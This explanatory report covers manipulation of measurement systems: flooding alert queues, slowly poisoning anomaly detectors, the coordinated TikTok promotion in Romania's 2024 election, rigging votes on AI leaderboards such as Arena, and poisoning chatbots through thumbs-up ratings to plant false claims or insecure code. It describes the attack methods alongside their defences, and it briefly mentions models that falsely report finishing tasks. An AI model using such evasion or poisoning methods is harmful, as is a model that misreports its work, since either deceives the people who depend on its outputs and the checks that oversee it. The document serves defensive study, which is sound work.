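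| Higher threshold: report only the strongest signs | 200 | 3 | Faint attacks, possibly without any record |

Triage works well if the chaff looks unimportant. But an attacker who knows how the team ranks alerts can make the chaff look urgent and the real attack look routine. The top 200 may then contain no real alerts, which is worse than choosing at random. The team can guard against this by reserving some reviews for random picks, but the protection is weak. If the team reviews the top 160 alerts and picks 40 at random from the other 840, each of the 840 has only about a 5% chance of review.

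Grouping takes the least work when the false alerts are repetitive. In the example, the 850 false alerts come from 30 templates, so the team reads one alert from each of the 30 groups plus the 150 ordinary alerts. But an attacker can then hide a real attack by making its alert look like another copy of a false one. The attacker can also make every false alert different. Language models have made this easy, as the tests with paraphrased security warnings showed.

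A higher threshold shortens the queue before anyone sees it. Here it leaves 170 false alerts from the attacker, 27 ordinary false alarms and three real alerts, so the team never sees the alerts for the other two attacks. With triage, the unread alerts remain in storage, and the team can search them if an attack comes to light later. A detector that reports only what passes the threshold may leave nothing to search, and the team may forget to lower the threshold when the flood ends.

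It therefore makes sense to group first, rank what remains and raise the threshold only as a last resort. The team could also have a second program do the initial review, which would increase the team's capacity but give the attacker another system to deceive.

A flood can also damage the detector. If the detector learns from analysts' decisions, every alert about a real attack that they dismiss in a hurry becomes a training example labelled "harmless".

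### Teaching a detector a new normal

An anomaly detector learns what normal data looks like and raises an alarm when new data differs too much. Regular retraining keeps the detector up to date but also gives an attacker an opportunity to manipulate it.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, carried out the original experiment on slow poisoning. They used traffic data from Abilene, an American research network, and a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. The detector splits the traffic volumes on all links at a given moment, *y*, into two parts:

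*y* = *y*(normal) + *y*(residual)

The detector splits traffic into a part that fits familiar patterns and residuals that those patterns don't explain. It raises an alarm when the sum of the squared residuals exceeds a threshold. The residuals are small when traffic rises and falls as usual, and large when it suddenly surges along one route.

The attacker in the experiment plans a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a victim with traffic. To hide it, the attacker first adds chaff along the same route, making traffic there more variable. PCA bases its model of normal traffic on the largest variations, so the model comes to include large swings on that route, and the real attack leaves a smaller residual.

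In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), the unpoisoned detector missed 4% of attacks. A week of chaff that increased traffic on the route by an average of 4% doubled this share, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The attackers added more chaff when traffic was already high, which worked better than adding it at random.

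A slower version of the attack worked even better. When the attacker raised the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection reached 50%. The researchers called this the Boiling Frog method, after the folk tale about a frog that does not notice the water getting hotter.

As a safeguard, the weekly retraining excluded any traffic the detector had flagged. But the previous week's detector flagged each week's traffic. Once the attacker had shifted it slightly, it let through a little more chaff, and the next detector was trained on that chaff. Using more patterns to describe normal traffic did not help.

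As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced variance with a measure based on the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, have a mean and a median of 3. If the 5 becomes 100, the mean rises to 22 but the median stays at 3. The new detector was much harder to poison and performed about as well as the old one on clean traffic. It offers less protection if the attacker can shift most of the readings a little at a time, because the median then shifts too.

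Some later detectors have proved harder to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested neural network detectors that keep retraining on data from industrial plants and found them fairly robust. The attacker has to make every false reading pass as normal without causing the altered detector to flag genuine readings, because those false alarms would attract attention. According to Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, attackers might try anyway because it is difficult to cause serious physical damage while evading an uncorrupted detector.

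Smith and Ingram warn that attackers can exploit the natural drift in a system's data. They call this poisoning in real time and consider it hard to prevent, because someone has to monitor the incoming data continuously. They cite no real attack of this kind, and the evidence for slow poisoning still comes from experiments.

### Comparing with a fixed reference

Weekly comparisons detect slow change poorly. If an attacker raises the baseline by 5% a week, the baseline after *n* weeks is 1.05ⁿ times its original level.

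| Week | Rise since the previous week | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% |
| 8 | 5% | 48% |
| 12 | 5% | 80% |

If traffic grows by 5% a week, an alarm set to go off when weekly growth exceeds 10% is never triggered. Comparing each week with a fixed reference saved before the rise began shows an increase of 80% after 12 weeks. An alarm set at 50% above that reference would go off in week 9.

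The drawback is that honest traffic can trigger the same alarm. If it grows by 1% a week, it will do so in week 41. Operators therefore have to renew the reference from time to time, and each time they may include poisoned data in the new one. Before renewing it, they should find out why the level has risen, and they should keep the old reference for later comparisons. A patient attacker can also slow down to 1% a week so that the chaff looks like ordinary growth, but would then need about 60 weeks to raise the baseline by 80%.

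A cumulative-sum test can shorten the delay. Suppose operators expect growth of 1% a week. The test adds up the excess over that rate, which is 4 percentage points a week in the example, and raises an alarm when the total passes 15 points, in week 4. It can detect slow drift because random ups and downs tend to cancel out, while a steady drift accumulates. The test depends on a good estimate of legitimate growth, which operators should base on data from before the suspected attack.

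Operators can also keep a fixed set of recorded attacks and replay it to each newly trained detector in a test environment. In the Abilene experiment, this could have revealed the rise in missed attacks from 4% to 24%, but only if the operators had checked each route separately. The network had 132 one-way routes between its 12 access points, so a 20-point rise on one route would increase the average across all routes by only 0.15 percentage points.

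### Telling an attack from honest change

The two attacks leave almost opposite signs, and each has honest causes that resemble it.

| | Flood | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | Jumps suddenly | Stays level or falls |
| Share of alerts that are real | Drops sharply | May look normal, because the missed attacks raise no alerts |
| Useful comparison | The previous day or week | A fixed reference and replayed attacks |
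| Honest causes | Breaking news, a faulty device, a crowd of new visitors | Growth, ageing equipment, changed habits |

Signs of a common origin reveal more about a flood of alerts than the number of alerts does. Atanasova and colleagues found that the emails in Operation Overload came almost entirely from Gmail accounts, often with addresses made of a first name, a surname and a number. The emails arrived from Monday to Friday, stopped over a long holiday weekend in May, and used identical text for different organisations. On X, ISD found groups of accounts that reposted a message within the same minute, and some TikTok accounts had more likes than views.

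None of these signs is proof by itself. Plenty of honest people use Gmail and write on weekdays, and a shocking story can prompt hundreds of genuine enquiries in an hour. But real enquirers usually word their questions differently from one another, and their accounts usually have unrelated histories. A filter that blocked every message resembling the campaign would eventually discard a true tip, so a newsroom should put such messages in a separate queue and check a few of them.

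A sudden flood may also be a diversion. If the chaff concerns one part of a network, the team should keep some analysts watching the rest. The same applies to a newsroom that receives 50 trivial claims on the eve of an election.

To investigate slow drift, operators need a record that the attacker cannot easily alter. If traffic on one route has risen by 80%, the operator can check whether the number of paying customers there has risen too. In a factory, the operator can check the maintenance log for a worn pump that would explain higher vibration readings. An unexplained rise on a single route or sensor is more suspicious than one spread across the whole system, but a new customer may have caused it. An attacker who knows about the new customer can hide chaff in the increase by starting to add it in the same week.

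## Faked popularity and a recommendation system: Romania's 2024 election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate who had polled below 1% a few weeks earlier, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Twelve days later the Constitutional Court annulled the vote, after intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign to promote him on the video platform TikTok. The case is a prominent example of alleged metric manipulation through faked popularity. There is good evidence of coordination and undeclared payments, much weaker evidence that Russia directed the campaign, and almost none about how many votes it changed.

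### How a recommendation system learns from reactions

Most videos in a TikTok feed come from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so a program has to choose them. Such a program learns from records of what people did with earlier videos: how long they watched, and whether they liked, commented or shared. For each viewer and video, a typical system estimates the probability of every reaction and adds the estimates up:

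score = Σ *w*ᵢ × *P*(reaction *i*)

The company sets the weights *w*ᵢ. Watch time is especially informative because every viewer supplies it, while most never press a button.

A new video has no record, so the system shows it to a small audience first. Suppose that it expects 5% of viewers to like a new video, and gives this expectation as much weight as 100 real views:

estimated like rate = (5 + likes) / (100 + views)

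A video with 200 views and 10 likes gets an estimate of 15/300, or 5%, which is average. If 50 fake accounts then view and like it, the estimate jumps to 65/350, or about 19%. If the same 50 accounts arrive after 100,000 views and 5,000 likes, the estimate only rises to 5.05%.

Fake reactions are therefore worth most in the first hours, when they can win the video a larger audience. What happens next depends on real people. If they swipe away, the estimate falls again. If they watch, their reactions soon outnumber the fake ones, and an investigator who examines the video a month later finds mostly genuine engagement. That record can't show whether the video would have spread without the initial push. (Votes that rank AI models are open to similar faking.)

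Comments can also connect a name with a subject. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) cites preliminary evidence that, in the Romanian case, a network of accounts generated fake engagement and triggered TikTok's search recommendations.

### The declassified documents

Georgescu received more than 2 million votes, or 22.94%, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes that the intelligence services and the Interior Ministry had prepared for the country's defence council.

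The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated back as far as 2016 but had done almost nothing until 11 November. The note does not explain how the service decided which accounts belonged to the network.

Much of the organising took place on the messaging service Telegram. One channel told its subscribers which hashtags and emoji to use, which videos to spread, and how to alter copies so that TikTok would treat them as original. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) calls Telegram the campaign's unofficial command hub. However, this channel had only 1,088 subscribers on election day and about 5,000 a week later.

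Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. But TikTok confirmed to the authorities that a Romanian named Bogdan Peșchir had paid $381,000 in a month to users who promoted Georgescu. The Romanian Intelligence Service also reports that a South African company offered influencers €1,000 to distribute a video.

Georgescu's posts also had an advantage that did not depend on fake accounts, because they lacked the label that marks a candidate's material. According to the intelligence service, TikTok classed posts from the network as entertainment and showed them without restriction, while it heavily filtered other candidates' posts. If so, the campaign exploited the algorithm's existing bias towards unlabelled content. TikTok denied giving him preferential treatment. It told the authorities on 22 November that it had blocked the unlabelled posts in Romania, about 30 hours after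 receiving the request, but the intelligence service says that people there could still see such material on election day.

The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* describes a separate campaign in which more than 100 influencers, with about 8 million active followers, talked about an ideal president without naming anyone. About 130 accounts used the campaign's hashtags, including one that means "balance and verticality". Commenters then wrote Georgescu's name under the videos. Most of the influencers did not know they were helping him.

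According to the same note, the ministry had not identified any artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, which is hard to reconcile with the intelligence service's account. Views of the campaign's content rose into the hundreds of millions only after 25 November, when the first round was over and people across the country were looking Georgescu up.

### The annulment

The Constitutional Court had ordered a recount and validated the first round on 2 December. On 6 December, two days before the planned run-off, it unanimously annulled the whole election on the basis of the declassified notes. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the Constitutional Court gave three main reasons: the platforms' algorithms had aggressively promoted one candidate in breach of electoral law, his material lacked the required labels, and the scale of his campaign contradicted his declaration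 that he had spent nothing. In that summary, the Constitutional Court does not name a foreign state or estimate how many votes the campaign changed.

Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a legal commentary, called the decision extreme and asked what had changed in four days. Georgescu took the case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost, but the judges did not examine the evidence against him. They rejected his main complaint because the right he relied on covers elections to a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of the legislature.

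### What TikTok found

TikTok first said publicly that it had found no covert influence operation around the presidential election in recent weeks and no sign of outside influence. Romania Insider's *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate* reports that the company had nevertheless removed over 66,000 fake accounts and 7 million fake likes between September and November.

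TikTok (2024) later announced action against 4,453 inauthentic accounts aimed at Romanians. IntelliNews' *TikTok reports intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania* describes a network that TikTok found in November, made up of 78 accounts that promoted Georgescu. VSquare, an investigative outlet, reports a third network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement.

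These figures are easy to confuse because they count different things:

| Accounts | Who reported them | What they had in common |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Romanian Intelligence Service | Sudden activity in the two weeks before the vote |
| 1,183 | TikTok, to the authorities | A campaign hashtag in every video; most belonged to real volunteers |
| 83 | TikTok, to the authorities | 2,912 comments combining emoji with Georgescu's name |
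| About 130 | Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs | Hashtags from the "ideal president" campaign |
| 78 | TikTok | A covert network promoting Georgescu |
| 4,453 | TikTok | Inauthentic accounts aimed at Romanians |
| 27,217 | TikTok | A seller of fake engagement |

The first and last numbers are of similar size, but that does not make them the same network.

### The European Commission's case

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms responsible for the risks their services create, including risks to elections. The European Commission can therefore find that TikTok's handling of those risks breached the act without establishing who ran the campaign or whether it changed the result.

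The Commission ordered TikTok on 5 December 2024 to preserve evidence related to election risks (Bâtcă, 2024). It opened formal proceedings on 17 December over concerns that the company had failed to "assess and mitigate systemic risks", according to Fortune (2024). Before the rerun in May 2025, TikTok improved its labelling of political accounts and added 120 experts to its Romanian election team, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok established task force on presidential elections in Romania, EU Commissioner said* (2025).

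The Commission was still collecting evidence almost two years later. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the investigation now included evidence from other European elections, according to *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, a report by Romania's national news agency, Agerpres, dated 8 October 2026. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommendation system, but it concerned harmful content rather than the Romanian election. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) says this was the first time the Commission had judged that a social platform's recommendation system might break the Act. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit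 hole effect'* (2026).

### Coordinated by whom?

It is well established that people coordinated the promotion. Investigators have the Telegram instructions. Spotmedia's *France* reports that VIGINUM, the French agency that exposed the Pravda sites, also found several thousand accounts acting together to artificially raise Georgescu's visibility.

Coordinated accounts need not be fake, however. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) says the campaign did not use bot farms on TikTok, and that TikTok regarded the participants as basically "coordinated volunteers". Nobody found device data linking the accounts. In its first note, the service stresses that each account had its own internet address and treats this as a sign of deliberate method. But 25,000 separate supporters would also have separate addresses, so this clue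 has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Some of the money was Romanian, and part of it may have come from a rival party. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the "ideal president" videos to the National Liberal Party (PNL). According to Euronews, a company working for the party, Kensington Communication, picked 130 influencers, whose videos received 2.4 million views. Kensington denies promoting Georgescu. According to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, the company says its hashtag was "balance and sincerity" and that it was not involved in the change to "balance and verticality" on the booking platform.

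Snoop's report undermines one of the main arguments that Russia directed the campaign. The Interior Ministry had called the influencer campaign identical to one that Russia ran in Ukraine before the invasion, because both gave small influencers detailed instructions and hid the real client. If the PNL paid for the Romanian videos, the ministry was wrong to infer from the shared method that the two campaigns had the same author, which is the mistake that the makers of Olympic Destroyer tried to provoke.

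Someone could still have hijacked the party's campaign. The ministry found signs that some comments naming Georgescu came from fake accounts. Whoever ran those accounts could link his name to the ideal president in a hundred videos without paying for any of them, planting a false correlation in viewers' minds and possibly in TikTok's search suggestions.

The remaining evidence for Russian direction is mostly about motive and background. The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) explains why Moscow would want to influence Romanian elections and how it influences elections elsewhere, but does not mention Georgescu. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, points to a TikTok network affiliated with the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It also cites a report that AdNow, an advertising company with reported links to the Kremlin, directed at least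 €2 million to far-right Romanian media and influencers between 2016 and 2024. This evidence makes Russian involvement more plausible but does not show that Russia ran the 2024 campaign.

The second intelligence note adds that a state actor "allegedly" coordinated the accounts, but it names no state and gives no evidence. It also reports over 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, with methods and resources typical of a state-sponsored attacker. The service had no clear data on who the attacker was or whether the attacks affected the election. Even if Russia was responsible for the cyberattacks, someone else could have run the TikTok campaign.

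After the 2025 rerun, VSquare wrote that one candidate's main supporter had been formally accused of buying votes, but that nobody had yet proved Russian influence. The agencies may hold evidence they have not published. The public evidence of undeclared domestic promotion includes payment records, while Russian direction remains a reasonable suspicion.

### Real support and changed votes

IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* argues that a protest vote against the established parties explains the result better than Russian interference does. The rerun offers some support for this, since it showed that there was a large audience for this kind of politics. George Simion, a far-right candidate, won 40.96% in the first round (Preoteasa, 2025, *New elections in Romania*), although he lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, who got just over 53%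 (EDMO, 2025). But the annulment itself may have angered people into voting for Simion, and Preoteasa describes coordinated online campaigns around the rerun too.

The Romanian Intelligence Service's first note asserts that the TikTok campaign ensured Georgescu's victory. It bases this on the timing of his rise in the polls. He polled below 1% from 30 October to 5 November, 6.2% from 15 to 20 November and 10.6% on 20–21 November. The network became fully active on 11 November, between the first two of these polls. The campaign could have caused the rise, but growing popularity also leads to more posts. The last poll also showed less than half of his eventual vote share, so these polls are weak evidence of when opinion changed.

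The polling company INSCOP found that his support was strongest in the age groups most active on TikTok, according to VSquare. This doesn't show that the campaign won their votes either, because those voters may have had other reasons to reject the older parties. A better test would compare similar people who saw different amounts of the campaign, ideally with a record of how they intended to vote beforehand. TikTok could supply the data on how much each person saw, but none of the published evidence includes such a comparison.

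### Buying fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has repeatedly tested how easily a customer can buy popularity. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest test, run between September and November 2025. The researchers registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts, and bought reactions to them from commercial sellers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 accounts.

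The purchase was cheap, though its exact price is unclear. The report gives €252 both as the cost of these reactions and as the total for a separate test with advertisements, although that test's listed costs add up to €251. Ten euros would buy 156,000 fake views on X, and a fake TikTok account cost about 7 euro cents. At that price, 25,000 new accounts would cost about €1,800, far less than the $381,000 that Peșchir paid to real users. Old accounts with a plausible history are probably more expensive.

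The researchers then checked how much of the engagement was still online after four weeks:

| Platform | Still online, 2024 test | Still online, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 61.91% | 43.41% |
| YouTube | 78.71% | 56.20% |
| TikTok | 99.85% | 68.13% or 83.13% |
| VKontakte | 99.32% | 70.35% |
| Facebook | 93.48% | 79.40% |
| Instagram | 98.62% | 84.03% |
| Bluesky | Not tested | 100% |

The report's table and text give different figures for TikTok, but either would be an improvement on 2024. Within five weeks, however, TikTok had removed only 4% of the accounts that delivered the engagement, compared with 82% on X, so most of the TikTok accounts could still be used for other customers. When the researchers sent TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts only.

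Four weeks is also too long for an election, because the network in Romania became fully active only 13 days before the vote and reactions matter most in the first few hours. Delivery speed is a more relevant measure, and the platforms have made some progress on it. Sellers delivered about 96% of orders within 72 hours in 2024 but only 76.5% in 2025. Delivery was still fastest on TikTok and Instagram, where most of the fake engagement arrived within two days.

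The experiment measured whether fake reactions were delivered and stayed visible. It did not measure whether they caused the recommendation system to show a post to more people, and a platform may leave a fake like visible but ignore it when ranking. The seller's location also does not identify the customer. One Russia-based seller in the study received an estimated $265,000 in two years, and anyone with cryptocurrency could have been paying.

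### Testing for coordination

Tests for coordinated accounts look for pairs that do the same thing at nearly the same time more often than chance would explain. Suppose that 50 accounts each post once at a random minute of the day. They form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 1,440 chance of sharing a minute:

1,225 / 1,440 ≈ 0.85 pairs

Hundreds of matching pairs would suggest coordination if people posted at random times, but they don't. If *p*(*m*) is the share of posts that normally fall in minute *m*, the expected number of matching pairs is 1,225 × Σ *p*(*m*)², which grows as posts become concentrated in fewer minutes.

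| When the 50 accounts post | Pairs expected to share a minute |
|---|---|
| At any time of day | 0.85 |
| Within the same four evening hours | 5.1 |
| Within ten minutes of the end of a televised debate | About 120 |

The number of accounts matters even more. Among 25,000 accounts posting at random times, about 217,000 pairs would post in the same minute each day. An analyst who applied a threshold of "hundreds of pairs" to a network of that size would mistake chance for coordination.

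Counting pairs can also exaggerate a single event. If 25 of the 50 accounts post in the same minute, they produce 300 pairs, perhaps because all 25 reacted to the same goal in a football match. Repeated matches between the same accounts are better evidence of coordination. If the 50 accounts each post once a day for two weeks, always in the same four evening hours but otherwise independently, the expected number of pairs that share a minute on three or more days is only about 0.03. A dozen such pairs would be hard to explain by habit, unless the same regular broadcast or notification prompts all the accounts.

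On TikTok, researchers also have to decide what counts as the same action. Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, examined 24,463 videos from the two weeks before the 2024 European Parliament election in Germany. They compared music, speech, images, descriptions and hashtags separately, then linked accounts that had posted similar material at similar times. The groups they found depended on which of these features they compared. Looking for similar rather than identical material helps detect altered copies, which the Telegram channel in Romania recommended, but raises the risk of false alarms. Popular sounds, for instance, link thousands of videos that have nothing else in common.

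When accounts post at similar times, other clues can strengthen the case that they are coordinated. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a cluster of 68 accounts that posted identical content. Of these, 21 had automatically generated names made of the word "user" and a long number. In another cluster, accounts named after a presidential candidate posted within five-minute intervals and used no hashtags, which is unusual on TikTok.

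None of this evidence separates bots from people who follow instructions. Wohlert and colleagues point out that sincere political campaigns also coordinate. A fan who copies a hashtag from Telegram leaves the same public trace as a paid influencer or a bot. Telling them apart requires payment records, device data and login histories, most of which only the platform holds.

TikTok could also measure directly whether suspicious accounts affect its rankings by recalculating a video's score using only reactions from a trusted set of accounts with long, varied and checked histories. It could then investigate videos whose scores drop sharply. An account's age is not enough to establish trust, since some of the Romanian accounts had lain dormant for years. A sharp drop could also have an innocent cause, because an election brings in many genuine newcomers, and a candidate who appeals to them would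 lose more from the recalculation than one with an established following. A reviewer should therefore check the video before TikTok restricts it, and during a two-week surge would have to decide within hours.

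## Rigged votes and ratings: leaderboards and user feedback

Public votes rank AI models as well as videos. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best-known leaderboard, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Developers also collect ratings from users of their own chatbots and use those ratings to train later versions. Dishonest votes could change a model's reputation, and dishonest ratings could change how it behaves. The evidence for both effects comes from experiments.

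### How votes become ratings

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the result of a match from the difference between two ratings. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, use this formula, where *a* and *b* are the ratings of models A and B:

*P*(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A program chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each match, and people still call Arena's ratings Elo scores.

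If A leads B by 10 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−10/400)) ≈ 0.514, or 51.4%

In 1,000 matches between A and B, A would win about 514 and B about 486. If only these matches counted, another 29 votes for B would erase A's lead. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of matches.

The best models are even closer together. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that the top three had 1,507, 1,505 and 1,504 points in the first week of September 2026, and that all of the top ten had more than 1,492. The leader had 27,189 votes, and its 2-point lead was smaller than its 5-point margin of error. If a model with *n* votes wins about half its matches and the other ratings stay the same, *k* extra losses lower its rating by roughly 347*k*/*n* points. By this estimate, about 160 extra losses would have erased that lead.

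Surprising results also move a rating more than expected ones. If a model should beat a weak opponent 90% of the time, it loses about nine times as many points for a defeat as it gains for a win. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in older Arena data, where removing two of 57,477 votes changed which version of GPT-4 came first. In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The researchers searched for those two votes, and removing two at random would almost certainly not have changed the leader. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, though comparing only six models may also have helped.

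### Recognising an anonymous model

Arena hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, and it discards votes when an answer reveals a name. But different models' answers still differ in vocabulary and length. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers that counted the words in an answer. With the best prompts, a classifier could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model, for most of the 22 models tested.

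They then simulated an attacker on about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted only when the classifier recognised the target model, so it had to send many more prompts than it cast votes.

| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Min and colleagues also used matches that didn't include the target model. Because the program fits all the ratings together, a vote between B and C can help A, for instance by lowering a rival just above it. In an idealised simulation where the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 dishonest votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target's own matches. In several of their tests, the target started around 92nd place out of 129, far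 from the ranks that attract publicity. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and an imperfect classifier, the target rose by an average of three or five places, depending on how much voting data the attacker had.

Neither group cast dishonest votes on the live site. Min and colleagues collected real answers from it to check their classifier, which recognised 22 to 30 of every 30.

### The operators' defences

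Both groups warned the operators in August and September 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast users could act and a check for malicious voters. According to Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the operators then began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs.

Without defences, the attack would have cost about $440, the price of building the classifier. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also suggest rejecting repeated prompts, so that the attacker would have to spend about $2.20 on each new one. At that price, the 45,000 prompts needed to move from second place to first would cost $99,000. This would deter a prankster but probably not a state. The defence would also do less to stop a developer from promoting its own model, because the developer could recognise its model's answers by a hidden watermark.

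### Manipulation with honest votes

Some methods work without anyone voting against their real preference. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. In one, the attacker asks questions only in an area where the target model does well, then votes for whichever answer is better. Adding matches in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th.

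Another method adds copies of a third model that the target usually beats but its rivals often don't. Ten copies raised one model from 19th place to 4th. Combining this method with selected prompts raised models by up to 45 places, although only nine gained more than ten places.

These tests added up to 10,000 matches, or about 10% of the dataset. The number of matches needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so honest votes dilute manipulated ones. In the gibberish experiment, by contrast, clean text barely diluted the 250 poisoned documents. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 10% would be more than 500,000. Its code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the test dataset, which makes them easier targets.

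### A larger business with closer ranks

Arena began as a university research project in 2023 and is now a company with a financial stake in its credibility. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI laboratory uses Arena and that paid evaluations bring in $100 million a year at the current rate. In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It has also added an alignment ranking, which covers whether models do things nobody asked for or falsely report finishing a task.

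Arena's April 2026 policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. The company publishes its ranking code and some of its votes so outsiders can check the results. Researchers have used this material to simulate attacks, and an attacker could use it to rehearse one.

Developers may also test several unreleased versions of a model in private and release the one that scores best. After 1,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer tested ten equally good versions, the highest score would exceed the true rating by about 17 points on average, more than the gap between first and tenth place in September. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which should remove the advantage. Critics have argued that private testing and uneven sampling favour some developers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard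 Illusion' Writeup* defends the platform's integrity and explains that the platform shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience.

### Ratings that change the model

False ratings can change a model's answers as well as its reputation if the ratings are used for training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and give thumbs up or down, like any other user. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives the false one a thumbs up when it appears. Training on these ratings makes the model more likely to produce the false statement, even when a later user asks an ordinary question.

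The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which were poisoned. In one test, they tried to make the model treat an invented animal called a "wag" as real.

| Planted behaviour | Before, multiple choice | After, multiple choice | After, open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | No lasting effect |
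| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure computer code | Not stated | 53% | 60% |

The difference between the last two columns matters because users rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from. For the invented animal and the financial news, the model went back to its earlier answers on open questions, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The attack worked better for the planted code, probably because the model could already write such code and only had to be trained to do so more often.

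In the multiple-choice tests of false news, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, as it had on the number of poisoned documents in pretraining. One hundred poisoned ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate. But the ordinary ratings were about other subjects. A real chatbot's users would also rate honest answers about the stock market, which should make the attack harder.

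The training method also made a large difference. With another common method, the planted claim appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. These effects are much weaker than the main results, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. The researchers did not test a commercial chatbot's feedback system, whose safeguards outsiders cannot see.

These experiments show that attackers can use ordinary feedback tools to train false claims and unwanted behaviour into a chatbot, but they don't show that a few hundred ratings can make it give false answers to everyone. The insecure code is the most worrying result because it appeared in open-ended answers after only 200 poisoned ratings.

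As with backdoors, general ability scores barely changed, so they are a poor way to detect the attack. The developer can do better by limiting how much any account can contribute, looking for many ratings that reward the same unusual claim, and asking the new model a fixed set of factual and coding questions before release. The developer can also train a small model with and without feedback from new accounts and compare the answers.

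Honest feedback can also cause harm. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. Such a user may not be trying to poison the model, so a harmful rating is weak evidence of an attack. A few experts who repeatedly correct a common error could look like a coordinated group, so developers should check the corrections against reliable sources before discarding their ratings.

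### Unusual voters and honest minorities

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose that leaderboard operators calculate how likely an account's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user, and flag accounts below a 1% threshold. By design, this threshold also flags about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest voters. The method catches attackers who vote at random when the model they are targeting is not in the match, but misses those who vote in line with the public ranking in those matches.

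To catch accounts that base their votes on the published ratings, the operator could publish slightly altered ratings and look for accounts whose votes follow the alterations. This would make the leaderboard less accurate for everybody and would be hard to combine with publishing the code and votes for outside checks.

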